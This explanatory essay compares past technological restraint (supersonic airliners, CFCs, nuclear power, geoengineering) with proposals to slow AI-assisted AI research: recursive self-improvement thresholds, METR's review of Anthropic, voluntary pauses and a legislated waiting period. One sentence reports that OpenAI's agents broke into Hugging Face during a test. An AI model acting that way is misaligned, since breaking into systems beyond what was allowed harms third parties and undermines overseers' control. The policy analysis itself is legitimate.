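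William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with a few friends in 1967. Environmental groups joined the campaign, as did economists who doubted the aircraft would ever pay for itself. In 1971 Congress stopped funding the aircraft, and Boeing ended the project because no private investors were willing to take over. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

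The ban kept Concorde mostly to ocean routes, but the economics would have limited its use anyway. The plane burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. Pan Am and TWA, the most important potential buyers, gave up their options in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. (They knew the FAA had proposed a ban in 1970, so the rule may still have influenced them.) The ban did not affect the busy route between London and New York, yet only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned when service began, ever flew Concorde regularly. The Soviet Union allowed its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, to fly over land, but withdrew it from passenger service after 55 flights.

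The end of the American project therefore had at least two sufficient causes. Without government money Boeing could not have built the aircraft, and with it the company might have produced another Concorde, which would have flown at a loss for as long as the government was willing to pay. The ban probably had more effect later. Companies had little reason to develop a quieter or more economical aircraft if airlines could not fly it between New York and Los Angeles, and exemptions were available only for research and testing.

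The reversal began on 6 June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later the agency published its proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). It would replace the speed limit with a noise limit, allowing aircraft to fly at any speed if the boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, about eighteen times the proposed limit.

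One way to meet the limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Such an aircraft would fly much slower than Concorde, so the new rule would redirect the technology towards slower designs. The other way is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge into a loud bang. NASA built the experimental X-59 for this purpose. According to The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*, it had made more than 40 flights by 28 October 2026 and had reached about one and a half times the speed of sound. It had not yet flown over towns to find out what residents think of the softer thump.

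The ban was still in force at that point. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* dates the formal proposal to 2 July 2026. According to Rep. Troy Nehls, who sponsored a bill with the same aim, the House of Representatives had voted for it on 24 March. The bill was before Congress when the FAA acted. Separate standards for noise around airports are due in 2027.

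Popular Science criticises the FAA for proposing to lift the ban before anyone has tested the new aircraft on the public. The agency can reply that its objection was always to the boom. In 1973 it could not name an acceptable level of boom or reliably monitor one, so it banned the speed that causes booms, and it said then that quieter flight might become possible. A rule that limits an easily observed activity instead of the harm it causes can become too broad once engineers find a way to do the activity without the harm. But the old rule also limited the fuel use and high-altitude exhaust of supersonic aircraft, which the noise limit would not do.

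### Technologies that people passed up

AI Impacts, a research group, looks for more general patterns in what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three such cases, including nuclear power.

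Another is geoengineering, specifically cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists long avoided the subject, and campaigners stopped even small outdoor experiments, arguing that nobody had shown the method to be safe. This kept researchers from finding out whether it was safe. After an essay in a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

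The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers wait until enough people catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts thinks challenge trials might have brought covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines through ordinary trials. There was no general ban, and researchers had carried out at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases since 1970. But ethics boards have to approve each trial, and they face the same one-sided blame as nuclear regulators.

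According to AI Impacts, norms were powerful in medicine and nuclear power because they made people follow the regulations. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing among doctors as well as its chance of approval. In geoengineering, the norm worked by making the subject taboo among researchers. Scientists had the most influence when a technology was new, because politicians and the public looked to them to say what was acceptable. For decades, opponents also cited a few memorable disasters, such as Fukushima, though it is hard to tell whether these changed people's minds or only illustrated what they already believed.

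AI Impacts acknowledges that the weakest point is how strong the incentives to pursue these technologies were. The world might gain trillions from geoengineering, but a company that paid for it could not charge everyone who benefited. Vaccine makers would not have earned much more by selling the same doses a month earlier. A technology that benefits everyone can fail for lack of a paying customer even if nobody objects to it. The ozone case is a stronger test because companies earned revenue directly from selling CFCs. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case but has not investigated them.

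AI Impacts looked for cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, which favours technologies that people remember over those that never appeared. Suppose that governments tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 40. If historians remember 50 of the 60 failures, because those technologies are widely used today, but only 10 of the 40 successes, restraint will seem to work one time in six when the true rate is two in five.

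An opposite error is to credit the law with what the market did. Some of the ten remembered successes may be technologies that would never have made money, as supersonic airliners perhaps would not. Nobody knows which error is larger. To get a fairer sample, researchers could start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every product restriction that one parliament passed in a given decade, and follow each technology from there.

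Such a sample does not exist yet, so the three industries can only suggest what to look for. CFCs had few makers and affordable substitutes, and the restrictions on them came closest to ending production. Nuclear power was even easier to detect, but its substitutes did much more harm.

| | CFCs | Nuclear power in the United States | Supersonic airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | About twenty large companies in 1987; later some hidden factories | Four main reactor builders and dozens of utilities | One American company, with one rival project in western Europe and one in the Soviet Union |
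| Substitute | Other chemicals and processes, which got cheaper after the treaty | Coal and gas, with more pollution | Ordinary jets, slower but much cheaper |
| Detectability | Air samples reveal new emissions, but finding the source can take years | Nobody can hide a plant | Everyone under the flight path hears the boom |
| Duration | Limits since 1989, with no end date | Licensing since 1954; no new orders from 1979 to 2007 | Ban since 1973; repeal proposed in 2026 |

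## AI that speeds up AI research

AI models bring in money for further research and also do some of the research. At companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, models write code and run experiments used to develop the next model, which is then better at the same work. This process is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, no human takes part, and no company claims to have reached that point.

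### How strong the loop would have to be

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop must be to produce self-sustaining acceleration, their term for progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

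Suppose that a model scores one point higher than the last and helps its makers so much that their research effort rises by 15%. In the past, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort should eventually make the algorithms about 15% more efficient. That helps about as much as 15% more computing power, which has been worth about one point on the index. The first point has then produced a second without any more people or chips. In the formula, the three links multiply:

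1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1

Here 1 is the return on research effort, 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.718 times as efficient, and 0.15 is the fraction by which each point increases research effort. If a point increases research effort by less than 15%, each gain leads to a smaller one.

Cunningham and his co-authors put the actual productivity gain at roughly 9% for each point that a model's score rises. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers overestimated the gain, and research also needs computing time, which faster engineers cannot supply. They conclude that the feedback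 loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

The margin is thin. One of the listed estimates, by Anson Ho, is that algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

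The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 days each. If AI makes one step ten times faster, the total falls from 100 days to 55, but even eliminating that step would save only five more days. Cunningham and his co-authors name chips for experiments and good training data as other possible bottlenecks. They also think AI may improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at anything else.

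### What the companies report

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its systems, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used economic models to estimate the effect on productivity. If the code is as good and as concise as before, all of these models imply that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with him.

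Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the engineers' fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having technical staff who could do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is far behind them at choosing goals. That gap may be closing. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a test from the same report in which Claude and human researchers each made research decisions. The 2025 models made better decisions than the humans half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

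### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

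This is better evidence than a company's own claims, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also named two weaknesses in its estimate. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

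METR's report came after Cunningham's conclusion, but a doubled pace does not contradict it. Cunningham also works at METR. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even with constant staff and computing power, and at Anthropic these did not stay constant. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

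The most dramatic numbers came from informal staff polls. Employees using the best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in five points, so these answers would put the loop over Cunningham's threshold if fewer than five points separate the two models. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

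Anthropic plans to have much better protection against theft, and monitoring of all its AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In an August report, the company said it had not reached that point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later found the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably already reached that point.

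An estimate between 1.5 and 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above 2, and even that estimate required a year of test scores. A trigger based on it will go off late, and the company that wrote the trigger decides when it has been reached. METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's argument about automated research in the spring, in its review of the company's February risk report. It wrote that the staff survey behind the argument was too small and too coarse to show much, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

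### Who restrains the loop now

The most direct restraints on AI that speeds up AI research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It has still slowed down several times. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei says probably erased a significant part of a lead of several months. In the autumn, the company postponed training its next model from November to January to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

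Anthropic slows down when its managers think it should, and nothing obliges them to. OpenAI's restraint has also been voluntary. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

Withholding a model from the public does little to slow AI-assisted AI research, because the company can still use the model internally. Anthropic's employees felt 12 times as productive with a model that the public could not use. The company loses some revenue that would have funded later research, but it can continue its current research.

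In September the White House and six technology companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The binding laws mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. New York's law will add similar duties in 2027. The European Union's AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that its maker uses only for research. None of these laws limits how fast a company may use one model to build the next. Companies can also easily write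 compliance documents that don't reflect what they do. In a later post, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for real use.

Local opposition to data centres may be the outside check that has cost AI developers the most so far. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion cancelled over three years. The opponents object to the buildings and may have no view on AI research, but they restrict the supply of computing power, one of its main inputs.

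| Restraint | Who imposes it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | Anthropic | The loop itself, briefly |
| Delays and pauses in training | Anthropic, OpenAI | Particular training runs |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nothing directly |
| California and New York laws | State legislatures | Nothing directly; they require disclosure |
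| AI Act | European Union | Risks of models on the European market |
| Refusal of data centres | Residents and local governments | Computing power |

Only the first of these acts on the link between a new model and the research that produces its successor.

### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of progress overall. The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic has adopted a short version, waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances the frontier to research more capable models, though safety work is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require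 every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period which a qualified agency could extend.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delayed neutrons are a closer comparison, because a wait lengthens each cycle without lowering the reproduction number. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, the doubling time is proportional to the loop delay. Suppose that half a year, or 182 days, now passes between an improvement and its effect on the next, and that the reproduction number is 1.5. Both numbers are assumptions. The effect of an improvement then doubles in 311 days, and a waiting period changes this as follows:

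| Waiting period | Doubling time if every gain has to wait | Doubling time if half the gain avoids the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 311 days | 311 days |
| 14 days | 335 days (8% longer) | 323 days (4%) |
| 60 days | 414 days (33%) | 361 days (16%) |
| 90 days | 465 days (49%) | 385 days (24%) |

The percentages in the middle column do not depend on the reproduction number, as long as it is above 1. They are upper limits on what a wait could achieve, since delay matters less when research is slower. The company can also keep using its older models during the wait, and it can immediately apply some of what it learned while building the new model, such as a better training method, to the next one. The right-hand column accounts for this by assuming that half of the gain takes effect immediately. The wait would add even less delay if a company already spent some weeks testing a model before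 its researchers used it.

A fixed wait has more effect as the loop speeds up. A 60-day wait would lengthen a 182-day cycle by a third, but if AI shortened the cycle to 60 days, the same wait would double it. However fast the research became, gains that pass through the new model would take at least 60 days to feed back into it. The rule therefore damps acceleration without a new decision by Congress.

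A waiting period is meant both to slow the loop and to give people time to study a model before it helps design its successor. If 60 days are enough to find a dangerous flaw, the wait could be worth having even if it barely changes the doubling time. But nobody has shown how long finding such a flaw takes, and Anthropic calls its own 14-day period an experiment.

Other plans act on different parts of the loop. The newsletter ChinaTalk mentions the AI Futures Project among several groups that have worked out how the United States might slow AI development. In the approach it describes as most typical, the government restricts inputs to the research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate it. A limit on the use of AI could bring the reproduction number below 1, which a waiting period cannot do. But such a limit would be much harder to define, since researchers use AI for everything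 from checking spelling to designing experiments.

### Too weak, too powerful or impossible to check

Some critics want much more than a waiting period. The blogger thezvi writes in one post that society could simply stop the companies, and in a later one he calls the standard Anthropic holds up for the industry woefully inadequate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger replies that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone, since the objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

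Amodei wrote in a September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In the example above, the effect of an improvement grows eightfold in about 31 months without a waiting period. A 90-day wait adds 15 months if every gain has to wait and about seven if only half do. Anthropic's own 14-day wait adds between five and ten weeks. These figures describe how an improvement's effect multiplies and are not forecasts of when a particular model will arrive, but they suggest that 14 days is far too short to gain the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, and that 90 days could be enough only under favourable assumptions.

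Other critics think the plan gives the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could halt it. He also expects the large companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

The second worry applies more to audits and risk reports than to the waiting period, which would fall on the leading companies and would not affect a small one until it reached the frontier. The first is harder to answer, because an agency that can extend the wait could use that power to favour one company over another. A fixed period would remove this danger, but then nobody could extend it for a model that looked unsafe on day 89. Amodei wants a federal law that would still let states go further in most areas and let people sue AI companies, so a captured agency would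 not be the only check.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can verify Anthropic's restraint. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The newsletter accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic reported it to investors in an October filing for its sale of shares, where a false statement would have legal consequences. But Anthropic also draws the line between research that makes models more capable, which the 14-day rule forbids, and safety research, which it allows, and the same experiment may serve both.

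The newsletter suggests that the announcement probably had more to do with the share price. Anthropic's shares had started trading 11 days earlier, and on 30 November they rose by about 7%. The newsletter acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay's effect can't be isolated.

For verification, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They could in principle check records of which model the researchers used and when, so a waiting period should be easier to verify than a vague promise to be careful. According to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's investigation shows both what such access can achieve and how little the public may learn from it. Thezvi also relays journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would require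 neither a new law nor the company's consent.

A company that slows down alone takes a risk. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, a Google manager said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would bind Google as well, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

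### If the United States slows down, does China?

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, but ChinaTalk argues that they would slow down too, because they get much of their progress by following American companies. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow. Many people assume instead that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed and eventually take the lead.

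The first number comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the estimated lead.

The second comes from IFP, an American think tank. It estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. From the few published experiments, such as those by the Chinese company DeepSeek, IFP estimated that Chinese companies recover 6.5 months of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on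 the answers of a better one. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI measured.

The agreement is reassuring, but the estimate of 6.5 months rests on scarce evidence, and other estimates vary considerably. ChinaTalk puts the true benefit of following somewhat higher, because a company that is a few months behind can also buy the same training data more cheaply and copy methods that others have already tested. Chinese companies might instead make up for their lack of chips with better algorithms, though ChinaTalk doubts this because a company with more chips can run more experiments.

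The effect of a slowdown depends on its form. If American companies kept building models but released each one six months later, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it restricted the research itself.

If Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones, slowing the Americans would slow them too. Suppose a law cut American progress by a third for a year, so that American companies made eight months' progress at the old pace instead of 12. If Chinese companies kept their full speed, a seven-month American lead would shrink to three months. If half of their progress came from following the Americans and slowed by the same proportion, they would make ten months' progress and the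 lead would shrink to five. (The one-half is an assumption. IFP's estimate that following recovers half of the lead measures something different.) Even in that case, the lead would be gone after about three and a half years if the slowdown continued.

American companies are also trying to stop others from copying their models. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese companies can still buy access through resellers. Programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the steps the model takes, even if the company hides the model's reasoning. In one campaign Anthropic disclosed in September, Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at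 software engineering and long tasks.

If the safeguards work, they will change the case for an American slowdown in two ways. China will fall further behind, so the United States will be able to slow down for longer before China catches up. But Chinese progress will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown will slow China less. Slowing China would then depend more on export controls on chips.

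An agreement between the two governments would avoid the problem, and they have at least arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wants to go further and coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. The state-run Global Times called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Since the proposal does aim to keep China behind, the Chinese government has little reason to accept those terms for limiting the speed of AI development.
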